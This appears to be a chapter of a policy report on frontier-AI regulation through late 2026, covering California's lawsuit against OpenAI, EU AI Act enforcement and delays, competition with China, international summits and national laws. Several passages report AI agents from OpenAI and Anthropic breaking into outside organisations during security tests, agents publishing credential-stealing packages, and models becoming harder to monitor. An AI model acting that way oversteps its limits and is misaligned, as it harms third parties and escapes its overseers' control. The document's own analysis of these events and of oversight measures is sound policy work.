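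Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July hacking, whose victims included Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He relied on much older law, alleging that OpenAI had created a public nuisance and broken the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Bonta called the attack the predictable result of a culture that put growth ahead of safety, and "only one of 80 known incidents". OpenAI responded that he was singling it out over a problem that every major lab had found.

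Bonta wants $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). SB 53's maximum penalty is 400 times that. But SB 53 doesn't provide for the other two remedies he wants, which Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) describes: a court order making OpenAI change its practices, and the surrender of any profits from them. SB 1047 would have let him ask for such an order under a law written for the purpose.

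The suit offers some support to people such as Dickinson, who think existing law can handle AI, because a nuisance claim needed no new statute or definition of a frontier model. But the suit came four months after the hacking, and the court has not yet decided whether a badly run software test is a public nuisance.

### Auditors first, audits later

Since the hacking, California has begun to restore what Wiener gave up. OpenAI itself asked in August 2026 for a stronger SB 53, with mandatory monitoring of models during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. On 9 September, Newsom signed two laws about auditors. Mondaq explains how they fit together:

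- AB 1405 sets up a state register. From 2029, nobody may sell an audit of compliance with California's AI laws without being on it. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or have a financial interest that could bias them, and they must keep their reports for ten years.
- SB 813 creates a higher, optional grade called an independent verification organisation, for auditors who can show expertise in assessing AI risks.

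Neither law requires an AI company to have an audit. SB 813 gives companies an indirect incentive to get one, because if someone sues over harm from a model, a court may treat an audit under SB 813 as relevant, though not conclusive. Several technology trade associations still opposed SB 813, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

There is a case for regulating auditors before requiring audits. SB 1047 would have made audits compulsory from January 2026, when few organisations could have done them well and the state had no way to tell which ones could. Auditors' independence is also a problem. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs because they want to be invited back.

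Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up their implementation and to study the main ideas in the bill he had vetoed in 2024, including mandatory outside checks and an emergency shutdown. Wiener said he was glad that his 2024 framework was "still being used to guide policy in 2026".

The resulting recommendations, published in November, go further than SB 1047. The state would set minimum safety standards, and licensed auditors would test models throughout training and use. Officials might assign the auditors instead of letting companies choose them. Developers would have 48 hours to report a critical incident. The state could also limit the use of AI to design its successors, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). SB 1047 required companies to be able to shut a model down, and the new plan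 would let officials order an immediate shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. The company could then challenge the order in court, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

All of this needs new legislation, which lawmakers can introduce from 7 December 2026. Newsom and Wiener, who negotiated SB 53, won't be in Sacramento to finish the work, because Newsom's term ends in January and Wiener has won Pelosi's old seat in Congress. The next governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and "real shutdown authority".

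## How the European Union passed binding rules and then delayed many of them

The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, is much broader than either of Wiener's bills. It covers uses of AI such as exam scoring and credit checks as well as the most capable models. Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that other governments had mostly issued ethics guidelines and recommendations. The Act is therefore the main evidence against the claim that warnings about AI produced no law. But the European Commission had drafted it before the warnings, and in July 2026 the Union postponed the Act's largest set of duties a few days before they were due to begin.

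### A law modelled on product safety

When the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, its officials were thinking about biased hiring software and faulty medical devices, and hardly at all about extinction. They borrowed their method from European laws on toys, lifts and machinery. Under those laws, legislators set broad safety requirements and standards bodies work out the technical details. A manufacturer who follows the standards is presumed to have met the requirements, and can then put a CE mark on the product and sell it throughout the Union. Some riskier products first need a certificate from an outside body.

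The AI Act treats "high-risk" AI systems in much the same way. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants has to manage its risks, use suitable data, keep records, let a person oversee the system and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. The Act doesn't specify what level is appropriate, because the standards were supposed to do that.

This approach made the bill easier to pass. Legislators already knew how such laws worked, and businesses stood to gain because the alternative to one European law was as many as 27 national ones. Replacing national rules with a single European one was the bill's legal basis from the start, while in Washington the two sides fought over whether to replace state rules with a national one. The procedure was also easier than in Congress, because a Commission proposal doesn't expire with each parliament and no single government can veto a law of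 this kind.

### How general-purpose models got into the Act

The 2021 draft of the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models, and OpenAI lobbied in 2022 to keep its systems out of the high-risk category. ChatGPT made the lack of rules for such models hard to defend. In April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament working on the bill answered the pause letter with their own, which shared some of its concerns and promised rules designed for very powerful models. In June, Parliament adopted a version with such rules by 499 votes to 28. This is probably the most direct path from a warning to a binding rule in these years, and it depended on Parliament already having a bill to amend.

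That same month, more than 150 executives from firms such as Airbus, Renault and Siemens signed an open letter warning that Parliament's version would damage Europe's competitiveness. More serious resistance came in November, when France, Germany and Italy rejected binding rules for foundation models, the term then in use for general-purpose models. Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting over it. The three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation" instead, under which developers would publish information about their models and follow a code of conduct, with no penalties at first.

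Two start-ups contributed a good deal to this. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, was a shareholder in and adviser to Mistral, a French company founded that spring, and warned that the Act could kill it. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wanted the Act to return to product safety and not regulate models, the same argument Ng made for regulating applications. In Germany, Aleph Alpha lobbied for the same outcome, and had just announced more than $500 million in funding from backers including Bosch and SAP. The French and German governments hoped these companies would become European rivals to OpenAI.

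France, Germany and Italy could have blocked the law with the support of one other member state of any size. In the Council, where governments vote, four member states can block a law if they represent more than 35 per cent of the Union's population, and these three had about 47 per cent between them.

Negotiators reached a compromise on 8 December 2023, after three days of talks. It kept binding duties but put most of them on very few companies. Every provider of a general-purpose model has to document it, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Open models are exempt from most of the documentation. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", though its provider can argue that it does not. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the articles,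 which give providers of these models four further duties:

- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office;
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack.

No model that Mistral or Aleph Alpha had released by then came near the threshold, so the two companies lost the argument about binding rules but escaped the expensive ones for the time being. In February 2024, weeks after all 27 governments had endorsed the text, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft that included a €15 million investment in Mistral. Some members of Parliament complained that the campaign for a European champion had also served an American company. The small investment doesn't prove that, but governments had given a lot of weight to Mistral's independence.

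The warnings influenced the Act's text, but they do not explain why the EU passed it. The preamble lists weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control and models that copy themselves among the risks to consider. Altman had asked the US Senate for tests of self-copying in May 2023. The Act gives the Commission power to intervene, but developers do not need a licence to train a model in Europe.

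### Turning broad duties into specific ones

The duty to "assess and mitigate" systemic risk gives engineers very little guidance. Formal standards would have taken years, so the Act provided for a Code of Practice to fill in the details sooner. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), 13 independent experts, including Bengio, wrote the code with contributions from more than 1,000 companies, academics and other interested parties. *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook* (Jackson, 2025) reports that the code was due on 2 May 2025 and came out on 10 July, three weeks before the duties it explained took effect.

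The Code is much more specific than the Act about reporting accidents. The Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", while the Code gives them two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death. The Code's safety chapter requires signatories to write a safety framework and give it to the AI Office. They have to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, whereas SB 53 requires companies to publish the framework itself. But in many cases the Code requires tests by independent evaluators, which SB 53 does not. Signatories promise not to go ahead with a model if they judge its risks unacceptable, but they write the criteria for that judgment themselves, as the companies at Seoul did.

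Signing the Code is voluntary. Euronews (2025) counted 26 companies among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Anthropic also signed. Meta refused, saying the Code would hold back innovation and Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Musk's xAI said it "supports AI safety" but signed only the chapter on safety and security (The Standard, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*). xAI thought the copyright rules went too far. No large Chinese developer appears on the European Commission's list of signatories.

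A company that does not sign the Code has the same legal duties as one that does, but must prove in some other way that it meets them, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission has said it will mainly check whether signatories follow the Code and will give them "increased trust". It once could have made the Code generally valid across the Union by a formal legal act, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the law that postponed the high-risk duties, removed that option. Meta can therefore keep arguing that its own methods satisfy the Act, and the Commission would have to show in Meta's case that they don't.

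### The campaign to stop the clock

The high-risk rules had no equivalent of the Code. In 2023 the Commission had asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write the AI standards by April 2025, and they missed the deadline. Companies did not know in detail how to meet the duties due in August 2026.

On 3 July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to "stop the clock" for two years, postponing the duties on both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. A Commission spokesman answered the next day that there would be no stopping the clock, no grace period and no pause. Mistral signed the Code of Practice a few weeks later, so it was preparing to follow the rules for general-purpose models while asking to delay them.

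The Commission's refusal lasted less than five months. In September former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi called for a pause on the high-risk rules. His 2024 report on Europe's weak competitiveness had become a guide for the Commission. On 19 November the Commission proposed a pause in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). ("Omnibus" is the Brussels term for a law that amends several others at once.) The high-risk rules would start some months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were ready, and no later than December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for those built into products.

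Parliament and the member governments reached a provisional deal on 7 May 2026. They dropped the link to the standards and fixed the dates at the latest ones possible. Pala (2026) reported that legislators had hurried because industry and member states doubted that companies and regulators would be ready in time. The postponement took about eight months to enact, compared with 39 months for the original law. The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties would have begun.

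| Rule | Original start | Start after the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| First eight banned practices, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Telling people that they are using a chatbot or seeing a deepfake | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI content, for generators already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
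| Duties on stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties on high-risk AI in products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or of child abuse | None | 2 December 2026 |

The postponement may be permanent for some systems. A high-risk system lawfully on sale before the rules begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, and its manufacturer can keep selling new units of the same model. For example, an X-ray machine with a built-in AI system that goes on sale in early 2028 would have had to comply under the old timetable. Now its maker can sell it unchanged to private hospitals indefinitely, but systems meant for public authorities, including public hospitals, must comply by August 2030. The exemption probably matters less for ordinary software,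 which companies revise often.

### Missing standards or political pressure

In the preamble to the amendment, legislators justified the delay by writing that late standards and the late appointment of national enforcement authorities risked a large increase in costs. This is a serious argument, because a hospital supplier that guesses in 2026 what "appropriate" accuracy means might have to redesign and recertify its product when the standard appears a year later. In a country with no enforcement authority to punish violations, companies that spent money on compliance would also have been at a disadvantage against those that waited.

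Critics saw the amendment as a retreat, and pointed to lobbying by large companies and American pressure on European digital rules. The amendment was part of a wider package that would also have loosened data protection law. More than a hundred civil society groups called the package the biggest rollback of digital rights in the Union's history.

The timing partly supports them. The standards bodies had already missed their deadline when the Commission ruled out a pause in July 2025, so the missing standards can't fully explain why it changed its mind by November. The final text also doesn't fit the official reason well. If missing standards were the whole problem, legislators could have kept the clause that tied the start of the rules to the completion of the standards. They instead chose fixed dates, which are easier for companies to plan around but guarantee the longest delay even if the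 standards are ready early. Some of the amendments also have little to do with standards. For example, employers previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

Industry also helped write the standards that were late. Companies and consultancies supplied more than half the members of the committee responsible, according to a 2025 count by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory. That is normal for technical standards, which need people who know the technology, and it doesn't show that anyone stalled on purpose. But some of the committee's members worked for firms that were asking for more time.

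Two facts count against the simplest version of the critics' account, that the Commission simply gave in to the companies. The companies had also asked for a pause on the model rules, but those rules went ahead on schedule. The amendment also gave the AI Office new powers, which a Commission that had given in would be unlikely to have wanted. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes these powers and warns businesses not to mistake the amendment for a broad pause. The Office can now inspect a company's premises when it supervises AI products the company built on its own model, and can impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover.

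Some critics think the Union conceded too little. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the amendment leaves them almost intact, so the Union has "only bought (itself) more time". If she is right, companies will ask for another delay in 2027.

Most likely, unfinished standards made some delay reasonable, and pressure lengthened it and added concessions that the standards did not require. Whom the rules affected also mattered. The high-risk rules would have burdened thousands of European manufacturers, banks and employers, much as Colorado's law would have burdened businesses there. The systemic-risk rules apply to a small number of mostly foreign developers, nearly all of whom had signed a Code that was ready to use. So the Union postponed rules on discrimination and faulty products, while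 the systemic-risk rules, which were closest to the warnings of 2023, took effect on time.

### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to demand information, test models itself, order a company to reduce a risk and have a model withdrawn from the European market. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, that is up to $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. However, the European Commission says it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and use the formal powers if those are not enough.

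The Office also opened a secure channel for people who work with AI providers to report violations, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The employees who wrote the open letter of June 2024 had asked companies for a way to reach regulators, and Europe now has one that does not depend on the companies.

It is uncertain whether the EU AI Office has enough staff. KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* reports that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the policy group Pour Demain thinks supervising general-purpose models alone will take at least 160 people by 2030.

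The Office took its first formal step on 24 August, when it sent what it called a "simple request for information" (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Most of these concerned copyright and training data, and went to companies that had neither published the required summary nor taken part in the informal talks. The Office separately asked developers of advanced models about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release (Mondaq, *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). A false or misleading answer can lead to a fine.

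Some companies have changed their practices. OpenAI says it publishes summaries of its training data to comply with the Act, and even Meta promised in July to adopt tools for marking AI content, according to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026). But these duties are among the cheaper ones to comply with and have little to do with catastrophe.

In summer 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into three outside organisations during security tests. Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

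The Act may not have obliged OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* attributes this uncertainty to how legislators added models to a finished draft. They kept a definition of "serious incident" that they had written for products. It covers death, serious injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure, and "property" seems to mean physical objects, which the attack did not damage. The Commission's guidelines and the Code also include serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither is binding.

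A second difficulty is that the Act applies to models on the European market. OpenAI used the model mainly responsible for the attack internally and did not intend to release it. The Commission has a better claim because GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released that model on 9 July, during the incident. An attack involving only internal models might fall outside the law. OpenAI did not report an earlier incident in May, when its agents flooded a public software library with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. California's SB 53 has a similar gap, so neither of the two most important laws on frontier models clearly required a report of the most serious known accident.

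The Commission could close part of the gap by rewriting its guidelines, though a court might disagree with its interpretation. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information on how many incidents there had been, where the Union was affected, and what the companies had changed since. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

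By early December 2026, four months after its enforcement powers began, the Commission had not announced a fine under the model rules. That is a short time for a regulator whose competition cases often take years, but supporters of the Act are impatient. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk, said the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

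In an open letter to European leaders, Russell and several civil society groups asked the Commission to go beyond requesting information and, if necessary, to fine companies or remove their models from the market. They also want the Commission to be able to check what companies report, including how much computation they used. At present a developer calculates that figure itself and notifies the Commission if it exceeds 10^25 operations, so a company that undercounts could avoid the heavier duties without the Commission noticing.

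## How competition between countries moved governments away from safety rules

Governments considering rules for frontier models often heard that a country that regulates alone falls behind. The European executives who wanted to postpone the AI Act worried mainly about American companies, but in Washington the rival was nearly always China. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to replace state AI laws with a national policy, arguing that a patchwork of state rules would slow American companies and give China an advantage, according to *Nobody is governing AI* (Snow, 2026).

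The worry had become more urgent in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which nearly matched OpenAI's best public reasoning model. Nvidia's shares suffered record losses. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm had campaigned against SB 1047, called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) cites the phrase as a sign that the race with China had come to dominate American policy.

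The argument holds only if safety rules slow developers enough to matter, rivals have no such rules, and staying ahead makes a country safer.

### How much time rules cost

Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. An extra month of testing before release would use up about a seventh of that lead. If the length of the tasks that models can handle doubles every 131 days, as METR estimates, a month's delay would leave a developer with a model limited to tasks about 15 per cent shorter. A six-month pause, like the one proposed in the March 2023 open letter, would use up most of the lead. Competition is therefore a strong argument against a pause by one country but a weak one against a law like SB 53, which mainly requires companies to publish documents and report accidents.

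China's experience offers mixed evidence on whether rules slow AI development. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only at the end of August, after regulators had approved it. Yet DeepSeek developed R1 in China, where a company needs official approval before it offers a chatbot to the public. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that his company's main problem was getting advanced chips.

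A country's rules can also apply to foreign companies. The AI Act covers any developer that sells in the European Union, so it gives Chinese companies no advantage over European ones in that market. It puts European developers at a disadvantage only if they change their products everywhere to comply, or if the cost of compliance takes a larger share of their smaller budgets.

### What China's rules cover

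China already had binding AI rules when competition between countries was most popular as an argument against them. Since August 2023, its Interim Measures for generative AI have required security assessments for public services that could shape opinion or mobilise people. Companies must show that the model upholds "core socialist values", doesn't discriminate, respects people's rights and is adequately transparent and reliable (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*).

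A technical standard from April 2025 lists 31 kinds of risk to test for, including banned content, discrimination and unfair commercial practices. Under the 2024 version, a model was expected to refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions it should not answer. Officials can order a company to correct a service or suspend it.

Since September 2025, China has also required labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Providers must add one label that people can see or hear and another in the file's hidden data. Online platforms must check for the hidden label and tell users when they find it. Both sets of rules have all four parts of a binding rule. The government makes chatbots pass a political examination, so it is evidently willing to slow them down for something it cares about.

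The rules leave out nearly everything the warnings of 2023 were about. They don't require a developer to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or could escape human control, or to stop developing a model that could. The Interim Measures also exempt models that a company uses only for research or internally, so it can train a model of any size without permission.

Chinese officials recognise these dangers. The government's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a standards committee first published in September 2024, covers weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. But the framework is only guidance, and the safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024 are voluntary. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to make tests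 for catastrophic risk compulsory and to require safety frameworks from frontier developers.

Chinese developers faced some rules in 2025, so an American official who claimed that they faced none was wrong. Those developers faced no binding rules on catastrophic risk, and American developers faced none either until SB 53's duties began.

### Whether a lead brings safety

One reason to want a lead in AI is to keep authoritarian states from gaining power over other countries. At the Paris summit in February 2025, US Vice President J. D. Vance warned that buying cheap technology from such states "means chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", as DW reported. Democracies have good reason to worry about this dependence even if AI never becomes uncontrollable.

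The other reason is that a country with a lead can slow down without falling behind when its models become dangerous, and use the time to make them safer. This works only if somebody makes companies use the lead that way. A seven-month lead over China doesn't reassure a company in San Francisco that fears a competitor across town. Staying ahead also doesn't prevent accidents, as the one involving OpenAI's agents in July 2026 showed. And a country can lose its lead very quickly if a rival steals the model, so the AI Act's duty to protect the largest models against attack would help a country stay ahead.

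### Four summits

International agreement offered a way to avoid this problem, because no country falls behind the others if all of them adopt the same rule. Governments held four large AI summits between November 2023 and February 2026, and the joint statements from those summits show how governments' priorities changed.

At Bletchley Park, the United States and China signed the same declaration, acknowledging that frontier models might cause catastrophic harm. But in that declaration, the signatories also asked countries to consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation.

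The most specific text came from Seoul in May 2024, signed by ministers from 27 countries and the European Union but not by China. The ministers wrote that a model could pose severe risks if it helped people outside government obtain chemical or biological weapons, or if it evaded human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks would become severe without safeguards, and to develop proposals before the next summit, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The UK government called this a commitment by 27 nations in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, but the ministers had written only of an "ambition".

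The statement from the Paris summit contains no thresholds. Its signatories praised the two earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments companies had made there. The only risk they promised to keep addressing was the risk to "information integrity" (CNW, 2025).

Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said, according to The Washington Times (2025). He also warned governments considering "tightening the screws" on American technology companies that "America cannot and will not accept that". The transcript is in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025).

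The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement for nearly opposite reasons. American officials reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism and inclusivity, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. The British government thought it was too vague on global governance and too weak on national security. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, found it hard to see exactly what Britain disagreed with. The prime minister's office denied that Britain was following Trump, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

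A year later in New Delhi, 88 countries and organisations, including the United States, Britain and China, endorsed a declaration, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The text, reproduced in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), does not contain the words "risk" or "safety" and uses "voluntary" ten times.

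| Summit | Signatories | Severe risks mentioned | What governments undertook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US, UK and China | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" from misuse or loss of control | To cooperate and to encourage openness |
| Seoul (ministers), May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, including the US and UK but not China | Help with chemical or biological weapons; evasion of human oversight | To try to propose risk thresholds before Paris |
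| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations, including China but not the US or UK | None | To keep addressing risks to information integrity |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations, including the US, UK and China | None | To support voluntary initiatives |

None of the four texts created a legal duty. They are also imperfect evidence of what governments believed, because each summit's host shaped the agenda. France used its summit to announce more than €109 billion of investment, and India wanted poorer countries to have better access to AI.

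But the same change occurred in the G7, whose membership is steadier. In 2023 its members drew up a voluntary code for AI developers that included tests for biological threats and for models that copy themselves. Their 2025 statement on AI did not contain the word "safety", according to Kraus. The main risks it described were strain on power grids and some people missing out on the technology.

Trump's return to office explains only part of this. Kraus points out that in 2022 France proposed extending the AI Act to general-purpose models. France turned against binding rules for those models a year before Trump's election. By then it had the French AI company Mistral to protect, and its joint paper with Germany and Italy referred to the "global race of AI".

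### Pressure from Washington

The argument for competing was about China, but much of the pressure on America's allies came from Washington. In February 2025 Trump issued an order that threatened tariffs against governments whose digital taxes or other measures harmed American companies. His administration also lobbied against putting the EU's AI Act into effect. That June, it renamed the government's AI safety institute and gave it the job of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

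In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on large technology companies, and Canada dropped the tax the day before the first payments were due. The tax had nothing to do with AI safety, but like the tax, any rule for frontier models would fall mostly on American companies.

Davé (2026) reports in *AI Report Card Update!* that the law firm Lewis Silkin called this the "Washington effect" and thought Britain was the clearest example.

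### Britain's missing bill

The Labour Party won the British election of July 2024 with a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", according to IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*. In its first legislative programme, the new government promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech*.

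British ministers had planned a short bill requiring companies to submit their models to the government's AI Security Institute for testing. By June 2025 they had postponed it to stay aligned with the Trump administration and avoid discouraging investment, according to Mediafax's *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare*. This is unusually direct evidence that competition stopped a safety rule, and it casts doubt on Britain's denial in Paris. A dispute over copyright added to the delay, because the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, now wanted a broader bill that would also settle that dispute. The government's programme of May 2026 did not include an AI bill.

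Britain relies on voluntary access instead. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let the institute test their models before release, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said no other country outside the United States had access to nearly all major Western models (IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*). The institute's more than 100 technical specialists give Britain more expertise than most governments have. But companies can withdraw their cooperation. In October 2026 ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reported that the institute had "once again" received early access to major American models, so it had evidently lost access for a time.

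After the hacking incidents of summer 2026, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". In a statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Narayan wrote that the government could not rely solely on AI companies to assess their own risks. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied that the plans contained no new power, timetable or obligation on developers.

A week later the government proposed an AI amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services (Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). The amendment would let officials gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, according to Miller in *Cyber security*. When an MP asked for an example, the minister said he might have to write to her. Smith (2026), in *Britain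 is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause much more broadly, as a power to inspect AI companies and test their systems anywhere in the world. The amendment's reach will depend on later regulations. On either reading, it would mainly let officials investigate and would not set a safety standard for training or releasing a model.

In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in British rules in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), including the lack of a legal right to test models, of compulsory incident reports and of a power to stop a dangerous system. In a survey that Mediafax cites, 88 per cent of people in Britain wanted the government to have the power to stop such a system. Ministers had recently rejected an emergency "kill switch", according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play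 Catch Up*. The Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence, but the government does not back it, and such bills rarely become law.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham went back to diplomacy on 30 November 2026, when he said he wanted the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027. Under his plan, developers would disclose risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts would check their work, according to Lynch and Corbett in *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*.

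An international agreement suits a country with little power over the industry. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) points out that Britain lacks both America's influence over the companies and Europe's large market. But the United States is a G20 member, and Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). Burnham could give most of his four aims legal force in Britain without waiting for Trump.

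### Canada and South Korea

Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The bill set fines of up to C$25 million or 5 per cent of worldwide revenue for the worst offences. It would have covered "high-impact" systems but left that term to be defined in later regulations, and critics complained that Parliament was voting on a law without knowing what it would cover. In late 2023 the government proposed adding duties for general-purpose systems. A committee was still working through the text on 6 January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and suspended Parliament, which ended this bill and all others that were unfinished.

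Competition between countries helps explain why nobody revived the Canadian bill, though it didn't cause the bill to fail. Evan Solomon, whom the next prime minister appointed as Canada's first AI minister, said in June 2025 that the country should put less weight on warnings and regulation. He noted that neither the United States nor China wanted to accept constraints. Canada ended 2025 with a voluntary code and a safety institute that has no power over companies.

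South Korea faced the same competition and passed a law anyway. Its National Assembly approved the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, and the act took effect on 22 January 2026. Much of it supports the AI industry, including data centres, training data and start-ups. It also requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with generative AI. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same threshold as California's, must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and have a system for handling accidents.

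South Korea's science ministry can investigate companies and order them to correct violations. But the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), a fiftieth of the maximum under SB 53, and the government said it would impose no fines for at least the first year. International competition didn't prevent a binding rule in South Korea, though it probably helped keep the penalties light.

### Binding rules aimed at China

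The US government did adopt strict rules on AI when their purpose was to hold China back. Since October 2022, companies have needed a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to Chinese customers, and people who deliberately break export law risk up to 20 years in prison. Nvidia responded by designing a chip for China that fell just below the limits. A year after setting the limits, the Commerce Department rewrote them to cover that chip. It made this correction much faster than lawmakers have corrected any safety law for frontier models.

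Some American trade and investment restrictions applied to AI models themselves. From January 2025, the Treasury barred Americans from investing in Chinese companies that develop models trained with more than 10^25 operations, or 10^24 for models trained mainly on biological data. In the same month, the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required a licence to send the files of the most capable closed models to most countries. The Trump administration cancelled this rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, because it thought the rule burdened American companies and offended friendly governments.

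Officials could define a frontier model, set a compute threshold and threaten severe penalties without a new law. But a company could still train a dangerous model in the United States and release it to Americans without breaking these rules.

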